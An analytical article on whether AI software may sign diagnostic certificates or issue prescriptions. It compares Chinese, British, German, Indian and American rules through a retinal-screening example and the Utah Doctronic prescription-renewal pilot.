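# Red Lines for Clinical AI: Diagnostic Certificates, Prescriptions and the Reading of Eye Images

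## What the red lines allow and forbid

Some medical AI software reads X-rays, scans and photographs and reports signs of disease. Health authorities in many countries let clinics use it, and several also set red lines, which are prohibitions that hold however well the software performs. Two recurring red lines bar software from signing diagnostic certificates and from issuing prescriptions. A diagnostic certificate is a medical document stating a diagnosis, and employers, insurers and courts rely on it. A prescription permits a pharmacy to dispense a restricted medicine to a named patient. Signing certificates and issuing prescriptions are reserved acts, which only licensed people may legally perform. China states these limits more categorically than most countries.

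Suppose a technician in a Chinese county clinic photographs a diabetic van driver's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. High blood sugar damages the small blood vessels there, and the damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can go unnoticed until sight is failing. Software grades the photograph and flags referable disease, meaning disease severe enough that the patient should see a specialist. The driver now needs a referral to a larger hospital, a change of medicine, and a certificate telling an employer whether it is safe to keep driving.

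Software may do most of the work on the photograph, including checking that it is sharp enough, marking the damaged spots, assigning the grade and drafting a report. It may also draft the record on which the certificate rests, and propose a drug or check the doctor's choice of one, but a licensed doctor must make a decision and sign before the driver gets either a certificate or a prescription. The referral is the least settled step. Software may recommend that the clinic's doctor refer the driver and help find a hospital with room, and at least one draft Chinese standard would have the system send positive cases to a higher-level hospital automatically.

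### The documents behind the pattern

The permissions come mainly from two policy documents. One is the *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, a "reference guide" to uses of AI in the health sector that China's National Health Commission issued in 2024. Its first entry is assisted diagnosis from medical images, including fundus photographs (pictures of the back of the eye), CT scans, pathology slides and photographs of skin. The software is meant to find small lesions, measure them and turn the image into structured data, in order to detect disease earlier and reduce the workload of doctors who read images.

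A later entry in the Commission's list covers general practitioners in small clinics. Software may give these doctors a likely diagnosis and its alternatives, and may suggest further tests, drugs or a referral. Three more entries concern prescriptions. Software may help a pharmacist check a prescription before the patient pays, warn the prescribing doctor of risks and suggest drugs, and later explain to the patient how to take them. The list does not include issuing prescriptions or diagnostic certificates, although the Commission does want language models to draft outpatient records and discharge summaries.

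A use's absence from the catalogue of encouraged uses is only weak evidence that it is banned. The catalogue's wording is also uneven. Its entry on acupuncture and massage robots gives them "autonomous assessment and diagnosis" and doesn't mention a doctor. In other entries, software deals with patients directly, telling them which hospital department to visit or phoning them after discharge. Overall, the catalogue presents normal use as software preparing and checking, with a clinician weighing its output before deciding. This is usually called decision support.

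The second document, Implementation Opinions on "AI + healthcare", turned that picture into policy with deadlines. The National Health Commission (2025) and four other central bodies, including the planning and industry ministries, issued it on 20 October 2025 as an instruction to lower levels of government. By 2030, nearly all primary care is to have diagnostic aids, and the use of AI to read images is to be common in hospitals of the second tier and above (China ranks its hospitals in three tiers).

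Several of the measures fit the van driver's case. Primary-care doctors are to get help with diagnosis and with checking prescriptions. Provinces may organise image reading centrally, including the drafting of reports and suggestions for treatment. They may also build referral systems that distribute patients by urgency and by how busy each department is. The qualifier 辅助, "assisting", appears throughout the clinical measures. It is missing from a line on public health that calls for early "intelligent diagnosis" of occupational diseases, where employers have a strong interest in the result. The Opinions contain no explicit ban on AI certificates or AI prescriptions. Regional governments are now carrying out both documents together. Xinjiang's health commission, for example, bases its plan for 2026 to 2028, *自治区鼓励推动“人工智能+医疗卫生”建设应用发展实施方案（2026-2028年）*, on the catalogue and the Opinions, and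 promises routine use of image recognition in primary care.

The prohibitions come from other sources. National rules on online care from 2022 bar AI from automatically generating prescriptions, and Hunan province repeated the ban in February 2025, according to Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China’s Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025). In June 2026, a national standards committee sought comments on a broader principle, that physicians remain the decision-makers in medical practice, as Lexis China reported in *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026). The text most relevant to the county clinic is the Guangxi e-commerce federation's *AI+五官科诊疗规范* (2026), a trade body's draft standard without the force of law. Under the draft, technicians run the AI cameras, and a qualified doctor must sign any diagnostic opinion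 before it enters the file.

No official text found so far names certificates, prescriptions and eye images together, so the combination has to be assembled from several rules. The neatest statement of it comes from You Yunting, a senior partner at a Shanghai law firm, whom Lü, Lin and Chen (2026) interviewed for *患者自带AI诊断进诊室，医生为何先叹气？*, an October article for the business news outlet Yicai. In You Yunting's reading of current law, medical AI is an auxiliary tool that cannot independently issue a legally effective diagnostic conclusion or prescription, and a licensed doctor must review, confirm and sign the documents concerned.

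That is one practitioner's summary, given in an interview about who is responsible for AI errors, and it does not mention eye images. It applies to the van driver's certificate only by inference, but the inference is safe because a certificate is a diagnosis put into a form that other people may rely on. Still, quoting "the Chinese ban on AI certificates" as though it were a numbered article in an AI law makes the rules seem neater than they are.

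Chinese commentators treat AI's supporting role as settled policy. In *AI可以做健康顾问，不能当主治医生*, a comment in the overseas edition of *People's Daily*, Wang (2026) wrote that government departments and localities had repeatedly issued rules limiting AI consultations to an assisting role. Companies describe their products the same way. In *AI赋能千行百业一线观察│AI诊疗（下）*, a report by Yang (2026) for the Xinhua news agency, a representative of JD Health, a large online health platform, said that AI has no independent right to diagnose or treat and that the licensed doctor makes the final diagnosis.

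AI's role as an aid may be less settled in law than in policy. Legal Daily's *【法治舆情】厘清AI诊疗的法治边界* (2026), a November digest of press opinion, relays an argument from the newspaper *Study Times* that policy has already fixed this role, so legislation should also state that AI cannot replace a doctor's clinical judgement or final responsibility. This proposal suggests that the law does not yet say so. The same commentators want the law to specify how a doctor must check an AI result and how much care the check requires, which suggests that the duty to review is still mostly a principle.

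### The same line in Germany

German doctors' representatives hold nearly the same position, without any special ban on AI. The National Association of Statutory Health Insurance Physicians (KBV) represents the doctors who treat publicly insured patients outside hospitals. In January 2026 the technology news site heise, in *AI may assist*, reported on an event where KBV officials explained what practices may do. Jürgen Schröder, who heads the KBV's department for the law governing these doctors, said that no legal rule prohibits AI in a doctor's practice, but that doctors must supervise it at all times, check its results and bear the ultimate responsibility themselves.

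Repeat prescriptions show how fine the line is. Philipp Stachwitz, the KBV's head of digitalization, thought a system quite capable of recognising, from the dosage and the date of the last prescription, whether a patient can reasonably have another. Even so, the KBV holds that a doctor must make the decision. The KBV represents the profession whose powers are at stake, which is a reason to read its account as a position as well as a description of the law.

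Schröder also warned that doctors may not use ChatGPT to support treatment, because it is not an approved medical device. This objection does not depend on who makes the decision, and would apply even if a doctor reviewed every word of the output.

### Two kinds of law

The ChatGPT warning falls under product law, while the requirement that a doctor decide falls under the law governing professions. Nearly every dispute about clinical AI involves both kinds of law, though they cover different issues.

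Under product law, regulators approve a device for a stated use. The maker of a retinal grading program first states that use, such as detecting referable retinopathy in adults with diabetes from colour photographs taken with certain cameras. It then gathers evidence that the program does this, usually by comparing its grades with those of specialists, and a regulator examines the evidence before approving the program. If a clinic runs the same program on photographs of children, or a salesman offers it as a detector of glaucoma, the approval does not cover that use.

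The depth of the examination depends on the risk. China sorts medical devices into three classes, according to *監管概覽*, the regulatory chapter of a company's draft listing document. Makers of low-risk domestic devices file papers with a city authority. Medium-risk devices need a registration certificate from the province, and high-risk devices need one from the national regulator. Zhu Shida, a vice-president of the genetics company BGI, told Yang that the opacity of deep-learning algorithms is one of the main difficulties in registering an AI product in the high-risk class, because regulators want to be able to explain and trace what the product does.

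Professional licensing law allows qualified people to do things that are unlawful for everyone else. Doctors qualify by studying medicine, passing examinations and entering a register. In exchange for this permission, the authorities can discipline them or withdraw their licences. Zheng Xueqian, an adviser to the Chinese Hospital Association's committee on medical law, said in comments collected by Legal Daily that anyone who diagnoses or treats patients must hold a lawful qualification, and that rules for AI must not override this minimum requirement. On this view, China needs no special ban on diagnostic certificates issued by AI because software is not on the register.

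American doctors have had to argue more explicitly that AI should not be licensed. The American Medical Association (AMA), the country's main doctors' organisation, answers the question in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* with "Not AI" in the full title. The AMA's *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal submitted to the association in March 2026, called for model legislation to stop the federation of state medical boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". It also sought a declaration in law that AI will not substitute for a physician in prescribing. Such proposals make sense only if a legislature could choose otherwise. The licensing barrier is firm while it stands, but it is a political decision, and improvements in the software do not change it.

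In the county clinic, device approval covers only the software's grade, which a regulator has accepted as good enough for the stated purpose. It does not allow the software to sign the driver's certificate. An eye specialist's licence covers that signature, but it does not make an unapproved program approved, even if the specialist agrees with every grade the program produces.

### What a grade is worth

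Regulators judge a grading program chiefly by its sensitivity, the share of diseased people it flags, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears. Neither measures how likely a flagged person is to have the disease, which is what the van driver most wants to know. That likelihood is called the positive predictive value, and it depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people tested.

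The Guangxi draft sets a minimum sensitivity of 90% and a minimum specificity of 88% for major blinding eye diseases. Suppose a program that just meets these minimums examines 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 100 have referable disease.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referable disease | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No referable disease | 108 | 792 | 900 |
| Total | 198 | 802 | 1,000 |

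The program flags 198 people and is right about 90 of them, so the positive predictive value is 90 ÷ 198, or about 45%. More than half of the flagged patients do not have the disease. In general terms:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The program's positive predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the disease. If only 50 of the 1,000 people had referable disease, the same program would flag 45 of them along with 114 healthy people, and the value would fall to 28%. In a specialist clinic where half of the patients had the disease, it would rise to 88%.

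For a referral, 45% is a respectable result. Specialists examine 198 people instead of 1,000 and find 90 of the 100 who have the disease. The false alarms cause 108 people some worry and an unnecessary trip, but the more serious failure is that the program sends home ten patients with the disease. Screening, the testing of people without symptoms to find those who need a full examination, normally works this way. If the clinic instead issued a certificate for every flag without a specialist's examination, employers would receive 108 formal statements of an eye disease that the employee did not have, and some of those employees would be drivers.

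Prescribing raises a different problem because the right medicine for the driver depends on facts that are not in the photograph. Lü and colleagues note that existing illnesses, other drugs, and the state of the liver and kidneys can change a medicine's risk even when the correct medicine has been named. They describe a man in his thirties in Henan province who typed his symptoms into an AI system, bought medicines based on its answer without being examined, and arrived in an emergency department with liver enzymes more than ten times the normal limit. His doctor thought the medicines carried some risk to the liver. One case is not enough to tell how often this happens, but it illustrates the kind of risk that an examination before prescribing is meant to catch.

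Error rates can improve, however. In the same group of 1,000, a program with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 99 diseased people and only 9 healthy ones, for a positive predictive value of about 92%. If accuracy were the only reason to require a doctor's signature, the rule should relax at some point as programs approach that level. A red line is fixed, so its defenders need a reason that would still hold if the program were very accurate.

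## Certifying a diagnosis

One reason might hold however accurate the software becomes, and it concerns the purpose of a certificate. When the county clinic's software marks haemorrhages, small leaks of blood, on the van driver's photograph, it produces a finding, which is a claim about the image. "This patient has diabetic retinopathy" is a diagnosis, which is a claim about the driver. In a certificate, a named doctor vouches for the diagnosis to someone outside the clinic, such as the driver's employer.

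To get from the finding to a diagnosis, a doctor needs facts that are not in the photograph. High blood pressure, a blocked retinal vein and some blood disorders also cause retinal haemorrhages, so the doctor needs to know at least that the driver has diabetes, and preferably the driver's blood pressure. Zhang Peng, a vice-president of Zhujiang Hospital in southern China, told Yang that his biggest worry about AI was missing context like this. The software lacks such facts as a patient's recent surgery, or a family history of disease in someone whose lung nodule has not changed for three months. It can also go wrong over the order of events. One user whom Lü and colleagues interviewed had uploaded photographs of an injury taken on different days, and the AI mistook a late stage of healing for deterioration until she corrected the order.

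Developers can reduce these practical weaknesses by giving the software more of the patient's record. The gap is also narrow in some settings. Everyone who attends a diabetic eye clinic already has diabetes, and doctors diagnose diabetes largely by checking whether a blood measurement exceeds a set value. Certifying a diagnosis is harder to automate, because more data does not give the employer a person who takes responsibility for the statement.

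### What a signature sets in motion

A certificate lets an employer act on a doctor's findings, even though the employer cannot repeat the examination and usually has no right to see the medical records. In Britain the usual document is the fit note, still widely called a sick note, which states whether a patient's health allows them to work. According to the government's guidance for clinicians, *Getting the most out of the fit note* (2023), employees use the note as evidence for statutory sick pay, the minimum that employers must pay staff who are ill, and people without jobs use it to claim health-related benefits.

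Other certificates have more serious consequences. Insurers use doctors' reports to decide whether to pay disability claims. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, written recommendations from two doctors can lead to a person being detained in a hospital in England or Wales for up to 28 days for assessment. After a death, a doctor certifies the cause. Unless the case goes to a coroner, the family normally needs that certificate to register the death and arrange the burial.

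British law requires closer contact with the patient when a certificate has more serious consequences. Employees can certify their own illness for the first seven days. After that, a health professional must assess them, but can do so by telephone or video call, or from a colleague's written report. Doctors who recommend detention must examine the patient personally, and in 2021 the High Court ruled that this required them to be physically present.

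### China's duty to examine before signing

Article 24 of China's Physicians Law, in force since March 2022, covers all such documents. A doctor who signs a medical certificate must have personally (亲自) examined the patient and looked into the case. The article also forbids false certificates and certificates outside the doctor's registered field, so a dentist, for example, could not certify the van driver's retinopathy.

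Examining a patient "personally" may not always require being in the same room. Article 30 lets doctors provide some follow-up care online to patients with common or chronic illnesses, if their institution agrees. The law does not settle whether an online consultation can support a certificate, or whether a doctor who studies an AI-graded photograph has examined the patient. The closest it comes to addressing AI is a promise to use "intelligent" technology to improve village doctors' skills.

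Under Article 56, health authorities warn the offending doctor, confiscate any illegal earnings and impose a fine of 10,000 to 30,000 yuan. In serious cases they suspend the doctor for six months to a year, or withdraw the licence. The article treats issuing a false certificate and signing without a personal examination as separate offences, so a doctor who signs software reports without seeing the patients breaks the law even if every report is correct.

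So under Chinese law the examination already matters, whether or not the result is accurate. One likely reason is that an inspector can more easily establish that no examination took place than that a diagnosis was wrong. Anyone who practises medicine without being a doctor faces a larger fine, of two to ten times the illegal earnings, with a minimum of 20,000 yuan. If a company sold certificates produced by its software alone, the authorities would presumably impose that penalty on the company or its staff.

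### The Certificate of Vision Impairment

In England and Scotland, a consultant ophthalmologist, a senior hospital eye specialist, must sign the certificate that a patient's vision is impaired. The Department of Health's *Certificate of Vision Impairment* (2017), a set of notes for clinics in England, describes two levels, "sight impaired" (formerly partially sighted) and "severely sight impaired" (formerly blind). It requires the consultant to complete the medical sections but allows other clinic staff to fill in the rest. University Hospitals Bristol's *Certificate of visual impairment* tells patients that support staff can discuss the process with them but that the consultant makes the final decision. Under NHS Scotland's *CVI form explanatory notes* (2022), trainee ophthalmologists practise completing the form under supervision, but a consultant still has to sign it.

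If the patient agrees, the clinic sends the certificate to the local council, which should contact the patient within two weeks to offer support and a place on its register of people with impaired sight. Sight Advice FAQ's *What is a Certificate of Vision Impairment (CVI)* explains that the ophthalmologist certifies only that the patient is eligible for the register. Joining is voluntary, though some benefits depend on it. *Amendments consequential on the Care Act 2014*, for instance, added registration as severely sight-impaired to the rules for disabled parking badges. Patients certified at either level must not drive.

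Some rules give the consultant's signature legal effect beyond its value as evidence. Under *Persons to be treated as sight-impaired or severely sight-impaired*, the regulation behind the English registers, people count as sight-impaired if a consultant ophthalmologist has certified them as such. *The Universal Credit and Miscellaneous Amendments (No.2) Regulations 2014* went further for Britain's main working-age benefit and defined "blind" as certified by a consultant ophthalmologist. Under that definition, even a perfect machine measurement of a claimant's eyes would not qualify the claimant as blind without a consultant's certification.

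The Department of Health does give consultants numbers to work with. They record visual acuity, or sharpness of sight, as a fraction. Someone with 3/60 vision has to stand three metres from a letter that a person with normal sight can read from sixty. The notes advise consultants to offer certification as severely sight impaired in three situations:

- acuity is worse than 3/60
- acuity is at least 3/60 but worse than 6/60, and the field of vision has also shrunk
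- acuity is 6/60 or better, but a loss of visual field seriously affects how the person functions

A simple program could apply most of that. But the Department describes the groupings as guidance only, and leaves the consultant to decide, using "professional judgement", how far sight loss impairs the patient's daily life. Someone whose sight failed recently may cope worse than someone with the same acuity who lost it years ago. When nobody can measure acuity accurately, the consultant may certify on other clinical evidence. The Welsh Government's *Certificate of Vision Impairment Wales (2024)* also tells those who certify to consider whether the patient lives alone or has a hearing impairment.

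The van driver could have referable disease and still read the chart well. A British consultant would then have no reason to certify impaired sight, because the certificate concerns what the patient can see and do rather than the state of the retina shown in the photograph.

### The argument against certification by software

The case for keeping software away from certificates can be put in three steps:

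1. A certificate vouches that an accountable person has examined the case.
2. Software cannot vouch in that sense.
3. Therefore software cannot certify.

Someone who vouches for a statement invites other people to rely on it and accepts some penalty if it turns out to be careless. A Chinese doctor who signs a diagnosis risks a fine and the loss of their licence, and an employer or a court can ask the doctor to explain it. Software has no money or licence to lose, and withdrawing it from use punishes nobody except perhaps its maker.

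The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But "an accountable person has examined the case" combines two conditions, accountability and examination, and one can be met without the other. A hospital or a software company can make promises, buy insurance and pay damages. If a company put its name to every certificate its program produced, the software's inability to vouch would matter much less, because the company could vouch instead. It still could not claim that a person had examined the driver. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether a personal examination is part of what people rely on.

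### Laboratory results that nobody looks at

Hospital laboratories offer evidence that it often is not. Many of them use automatic verification, in which software releases test results without a person looking at each one. Take a blood test for potassium, which can stop the heart if the level is too high or too low. After the analyser has measured the sample, the software runs through a list of checks:

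- whether the analyser has reported a fault
- whether that day's control samples, which contain a known amount of potassium, gave the right reading
- whether the result falls within set limits
- whether it differs suspiciously from the patient's previous result
- whether damaged red blood cells have leaked potassium into the sample and raised the reading

If the result passes every check, the software sends it to the ward. Otherwise it holds the result for a member of the laboratory staff. Doctors act on automatically released results within minutes, sometimes in emergencies, although nobody in the laboratory has examined them.

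A defender of the argument can reply that a potassium level is only a finding, and the doctor on the ward still has to make the diagnosis. That reply is fair for potassium but weaker for tests where crossing a threshold nearly settles the diagnosis, as with diabetes, because the doctor has little left to add.

In the laboratory, a director is accountable for the procedure. The director approves the checks after staff have tested them, answers for how they perform, and can vouch for thousands of results without having seen any of them. Patients and doctors accept this arrangement, so the first premise is too strong as a general account of what makes medical information trustworthy.

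The arrangement works because the laboratory can test its accuracy every day against samples whose contents it knows. Nobody can prepare a control sample for "unable to work" or for the effect of sight loss on daily life. Grading a retinal photograph is closer to measuring potassium, because specialists can grade the same photographs for comparison. Some health systems already let software screen retinas without a doctor reviewing each image.

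### Breath tests and the law's choice of question

Courts rely on machines for decisions with harsher consequences than those of most medical certificates. In England and Wales, a suspected drunk driver breathes into an approved device at a police station, and the court can accept the printed reading as evidence. A conviction normally brings a driving ban. The machine supplies the measurement, but a police officer still signs a certificate that the printout relates to the breath the accused gave at the stated date and time. The defence can still challenge the device's reliability.

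Parliament made this possible by changing the offence. Prosecutors once had to show that drink had impaired a driver, and often called a doctor who had examined the suspect. The Road Safety Act 1967 made it an offence to drive with more than a set concentration of alcohol in the blood, whether or not it impaired the driver. A laboratory could measure that concentration, and Parliament later accepted breath readings too.

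Lawmakers could treat sight loss in the same way, by dropping the consultant's judgement, certifying everyone whose acuity is worse than 3/60 and nobody else, and letting a machine run the test. Certification would be quicker and more consistent, but it would exclude some people whom consultants can now certify, such as a patient with better acuity and a badly damaged field of vision. Whether a certificate needs human judgement depends partly on what lawmakers want it to mean. The breath test shows that the argument against certification by software doesn't apply once legislators redefine a decision as a measurement, though the test doesn't refute the argument itself.

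### Widening the group that may sign

Only doctors could sign fit notes until 1 July 2022, when nurses, occupational therapists, pharmacists and physiotherapists became able to sign them too. The Labour Relations Agency's *The Social Security (Medical Evidence) and Statutory Sick Pay (Medical Evidence) (Amendment)* (2022) summarises Northern Ireland's version of the regulations, which replaced the word "doctor" with "healthcare professional" and defined the new term.

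The British government announced the change in *More healthcare professionals given powers to certify fit notes* (2022). It wanted to reduce the pressure on general practitioners (GPs) and let patients get the note from whichever professional knew their condition best. Kieran Sharrock, deputy chair of the British Medical Association's GP committee for England, welcomed the reform. The association, which is the doctors' trade union, had long held that fit notes need not always be signed by a GP. A few months earlier, the government had also dropped the requirement for an ink signature, so the issuer's name and profession were enough.

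Since 2024, the Welsh Government has also let optometrists, who test eyesight in high-street practices, issue the Certificate of Vision Impairment to people with specific eye conditions, provided the optometrist is accredited in low-vision care. Other rules may lag behind such a change. The 2014 Universal Credit definition, for example, mentioned only consultants. China's Physicians Law normally requires assistant doctors to work under the guidance of a fully licensed doctor, but lets those in township and village clinics carry out ordinary practice independently.

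These reforms undermine any claim that only a doctor's training can support a certificate. They were made partly because doctors were short of time, and saving doctors' time is also one of the main attractions of software. But everyone the reforms allow to sign is a qualified person who can assess a patient and be disciplined by a professional body, so the reforms don't challenge the premise that the signer must be accountable.

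The rules on assessment count more heavily against the premise about examination. A British nurse may issue a fit note after reading a physiotherapist's report, without speaking to the patient. The report's author must be a health professional, though not necessarily one who can sign fit notes, so a report written by software would not be enough alone. Still, a signer who has only read a colleague's report is in much the same position as one who has only read a program's. The main difference is that the colleague examined the patient and can answer for the report's contents.

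A fit note also certifies less than its official appearance suggests. Under the guidance, the signer is liable only for having carried out a suitable clinical assessment, and the employer may reject the advice. The signer may also enter a less precise diagnosis to protect the patient from stigma. Simon Smail, a GP and occupational health physician in Edinburgh, argues in *The fit note does not belong in general practice* (2026), an opinion piece for the website BJGP Life, that GPs often know the patient's illness but not the job. He adds that their role as the patient's advocate may lead them to favour what the patient wants at the time.

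Smail would like long-term notes to move out of general practice, but he warns that a largely non-clinical service would miss some medical risks unless it had clinical oversight and a way to pass difficult cases to specialists. He thinks assessing fitness for work requires clinical judgement about such things as medication, the risk of relapse and safety, most obviously in jobs like the van driver's, where a mistake could hurt someone. He thinks the hard part of any reform is deciding who recognises a complicated case and "who carries the risk when they are wrong". Software could plausibly help recognise complicated cases, but it could not carry the risk.

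Alan Milburn, a former British health secretary, claimed in 2026 that about 93% of applications for fit notes were "signed off automatically", which would help the case for automation if it were true. Full Fact's *Was Alan Milburn right to claim 93% of fit note ‘applications’ are...* (2026) traced the number to the share of issued notes that declare the patient "not fit for work". Nobody knows what share of requests clinicians grant. Some doctors do sign documents that they have barely read, but this figure is not evidence of it.

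### A system that is never less accurate than the doctor

Suppose the county clinic acquires a system that has the driver's full medical record and can question the driver. Suppose also that it reaches the right diagnosis whenever the clinic's doctor would, and sometimes when the doctor would not. Then the doctor would be wrong whenever the two disagreed about a diagnosis, so letting the doctor overrule the system could only make the certificates worse.

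Several objections to certification by software would disappear. The system would not lack context or raise false alarms that the doctor would have avoided. A personal examination would no longer protect the employer from diagnostic errors. A doctor who signed the system's certificates without seeing the patients would still commit an offence under the present Physicians Law, but it would be harder to say whom the offence had harmed.

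The employer, however, could not tell from the certificate that the system was this accurate. Somebody would have to establish its accuracy, keep checking it as cameras and patients changed, and answer for the claim. This part of the objection still holds, though a laboratory director already does the equivalent for potassium tests. It supports making a named person or institution responsible for the system, but does not by itself require a doctor to sign for each patient.

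A stronger remaining argument concerns certificates that involve more than a diagnosis. "Never less accurate" makes sense only where there is a right answer to compare with, as there is when the question is whether a driver has retinopathy. Other certificates depend on whether someone's loss of sight impairs daily life enough to count as severe. That is partly the consultant's judgment, and the rules contain no independent answer to score it against. Researchers could compare the system with a panel of consultants, but someone would first have to decide that the panel's majority view was the right standard.

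Detention for mental illness raises a moral objection to AI certification that has little to do with error. A person about to lose their liberty may be owed a hearing before someone who can be persuaded and who must personally justify the decision. People disagree about how much this should count when an AI system would be more accurate. The objection is strongest for detention and very weak for two weeks' sick leave.

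The van driver's certificate falls between the two. It contains a diagnosis, which the imagined system could supply at least as well as the doctor, with the hospital taking responsibility for it. It also contains a judgement, for the employer, about whether the driver can safely keep working, which depends on how much risk to other road users is acceptable. More accurate diagnosis would improve the estimate of that risk, but people would still have to decide how much to accept.

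## Prescribing medicines

A careless prescription can injure the patient more directly than a careless certificate, which misleads the people who rely on it. Prescriptions are also far more common than certificates, and many only continue a treatment the patient has taken for years. Companies see this routine work as suitable for automation, and the American state of Utah is letting one company try to automate it.

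### The steps of prescribing

Prescribing has at least six steps, though it looks like one act because a single doctor often does most of them in a few minutes. The table shows the steps for the van driver, assuming the driver has type 2 diabetes and needs metformin, the usual first drug for it.

| Step | What it involves for the driver | What software already does |
|---|---|---|
| Establish the indication (the reason for treatment) | Confirming diabetes with a blood test | Suggests likely diagnoses |
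| Choose the drug and dose | Starting metformin at a low dose | Proposes drugs and calculates doses |
| Check interactions and organ function | Making sure the kidneys, which clear metformin from the body, work well enough | Warns about clashing drugs, allergies and abnormal test results |
| Authorise | Signing the prescription | Sends the signed order to a pharmacy |
| Dispense | Checking the order and handing over the tablets | Checks the order again; machines count and pack tablets |
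| Monitor | Repeating blood tests and asking about side effects | Tracks results and sends reminders |

Software does part of the work at every step except authorising, where it normally just sends the doctor's decision to the pharmacy. The bans reserve that step for doctors. Authorising adds no medical information. The doctor accepts responsibility for the choices made so far, and the pharmacist may then dispense the medicine. This gives the driver a second safeguard if the doctor thinks again about the driver's kidneys before signing, but if the doctor signs without reading, the driver gains only a named person to complain about.

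Many prescriptions allow several refills, which the pharmacy supplies without asking the doctor again. Once those run out, the patient needs a renewal, which a licensed prescriber generally has to authorise and a pharmacist typically cannot (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, Newsweek). American officials and reporters often use "refill" for both, which makes automated renewal sound more clerical than it is. Still, a renewal is simpler than a first prescription because someone has already established the indication and chosen the drug, so the decision depends mainly on whether anything has changed.

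### China's rules for online prescriptions

China's 2022 ban on AI prescriptions is part of the detailed rules on online care issued by the National Health Commission and the administration for traditional medicine. Doctors must confirm their identity before they see patients online. No other person or AI software may impersonate the doctor or take their place. The doctor who saw the patient must personally issue the prescription.

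These rules are easiest to understand in light of how some online pharmacies sold medicines. The customer picked a prescription drug before anyone had established an indication for it, and the website then provided a short consultation and a matching prescription. Software that can write a plausible prescription in seconds would make this trade even cheaper, because the website would no longer have to pay for a few minutes of a doctor's time.

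Beijing's health commission repeated the ban in 2023. Hunan's medical insurance authority included its version in a February 2025 notice about pharmacies where public insurance covers purchases. The notice requires online hospitals to consult properly with the patient or the patient's family. They must also send their prescriptions through a provincial electronic centre, according to Radio Free Asia. This should make it easier for inspectors to see who prescribed what. The ban was already three years old by then, though the notice looked like a reaction to chatbots because Chinese hospitals were rushing to install DeepSeek, a Chinese language model.

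The ban's wording, "automatically generate" (自动生成), leaves some doubt about what a doctor may do. Fu Jian, who heads a law firm in Henan, told reporters in 2025 that doctors may consult a tool such as DeepSeek for reference. In his view, a doctor who passes its prescription straight to a patient has endorsed the treatment and is liable if it goes wrong, which would make the prescription the doctor's own. The rule could also be read more strictly, as forbidding software to compose a prescription at all, whoever signs it. The Commission's later catalogue supports the looser reading, since it encourages software to suggest drugs. The abuse at the pharmacies also supports it, since the problem there was that no doctor had seriously considered the patient.

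India set a similar rule earlier, in its Telemedicine Practice Guidelines of March 2020, which bar AI platforms from counselling patients or prescribing medicines. AI may help a registered doctor evaluate, diagnose and manage a case, but the doctor must deliver the final advice or prescription directly. India's ban is broader than China's, since China's catalogue includes software that explains to patients how to take their medicines.

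The Indian guidelines also restrict what human doctors can prescribe remotely, according to how much they can know about a patient they have not met. Doctors may recommend some common medicines after any kind of remote consultation. For others, they need a video call at the first consultation and can then renew the medicine at a follow-up. They may prescribe a further group only to patients who have already seen a doctor in person for the same condition, and they may not prescribe narcotics remotely. Utah has tried a similar limit on software, allowing it to renew only drugs that seem safe to renew on limited information.

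### How the Utah pilot works

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it waive rules temporarily for companies that want to test AI. One of them is Doctronic, whose chatbot answers health questions and whose doctors see patients by video. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is, despite its title, the contract the two parties signed in October 2025. It runs for twelve months, with one possible extension of up to twelve more. The service opened in January 2026.

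Utah's licensing division promised not to enforce the law against unlicensed practice while Doctronic's software authorises renewals under the agreed conditions. It also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on those renewals, provided the doctor has no direct dealings with the patient. A renewal can therefore carry a doctor's name even if that doctor played no part in it before it reached the pharmacy. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, described the step as "giving something that is not human a medical license", though legally it was narrower than that.

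A request costs the patient $4 and goes through these stages:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label or bottle.
2. The software compares the photograph with dispensing records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. If the records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The software asks about the exact drug and dose, the reason for taking it, how well it works, side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and overdue blood tests, allergies, and symptoms.
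4. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.

The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a doctor at any point, and the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system. The software is not allowed to start a treatment or change a dose.

Under the agreement, doctors review fewer renewals over time. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal afterwards. From then on, they check 5 to 10% each month. Later accounts describe these phases differently. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) applies the first two thresholds to each group of medicines separately, which would make the first phase much longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a second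 phase in which doctors check only a tenth of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the agreement's.

The original list had 192 entries. Most are drugs for long-term conditions, such as high blood pressure, high cholesterol, depression and glaucoma, but the list also includes contraceptives, vitamin E and melatonin. It excludes controlled drugs and injections, so the van driver could renew metformin but not insulin.

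Before the launch, Doctronic offered the state a comparison of its AI with doctors in 500 urgent-care consultations. The AI's first diagnosis matched the doctor's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. This is good evidence that the AI handles new complaints well, but the comparison didn't test whether it can tell when a drug the patient already takes has stopped being suitable. Bressman thought Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the service opened.

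### The dispute over what a renewal requires

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter calling for the pilot to be suspended immediately. They wrote that every renewal requires a fresh clinical decision, because the dose may need adjusting, a new medicine may interact with the old one, or the treatment may have stopped working. They warned that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. Speaking for himself, board chair Alan Smith later gave the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if the patient develops a stomach ulcer.

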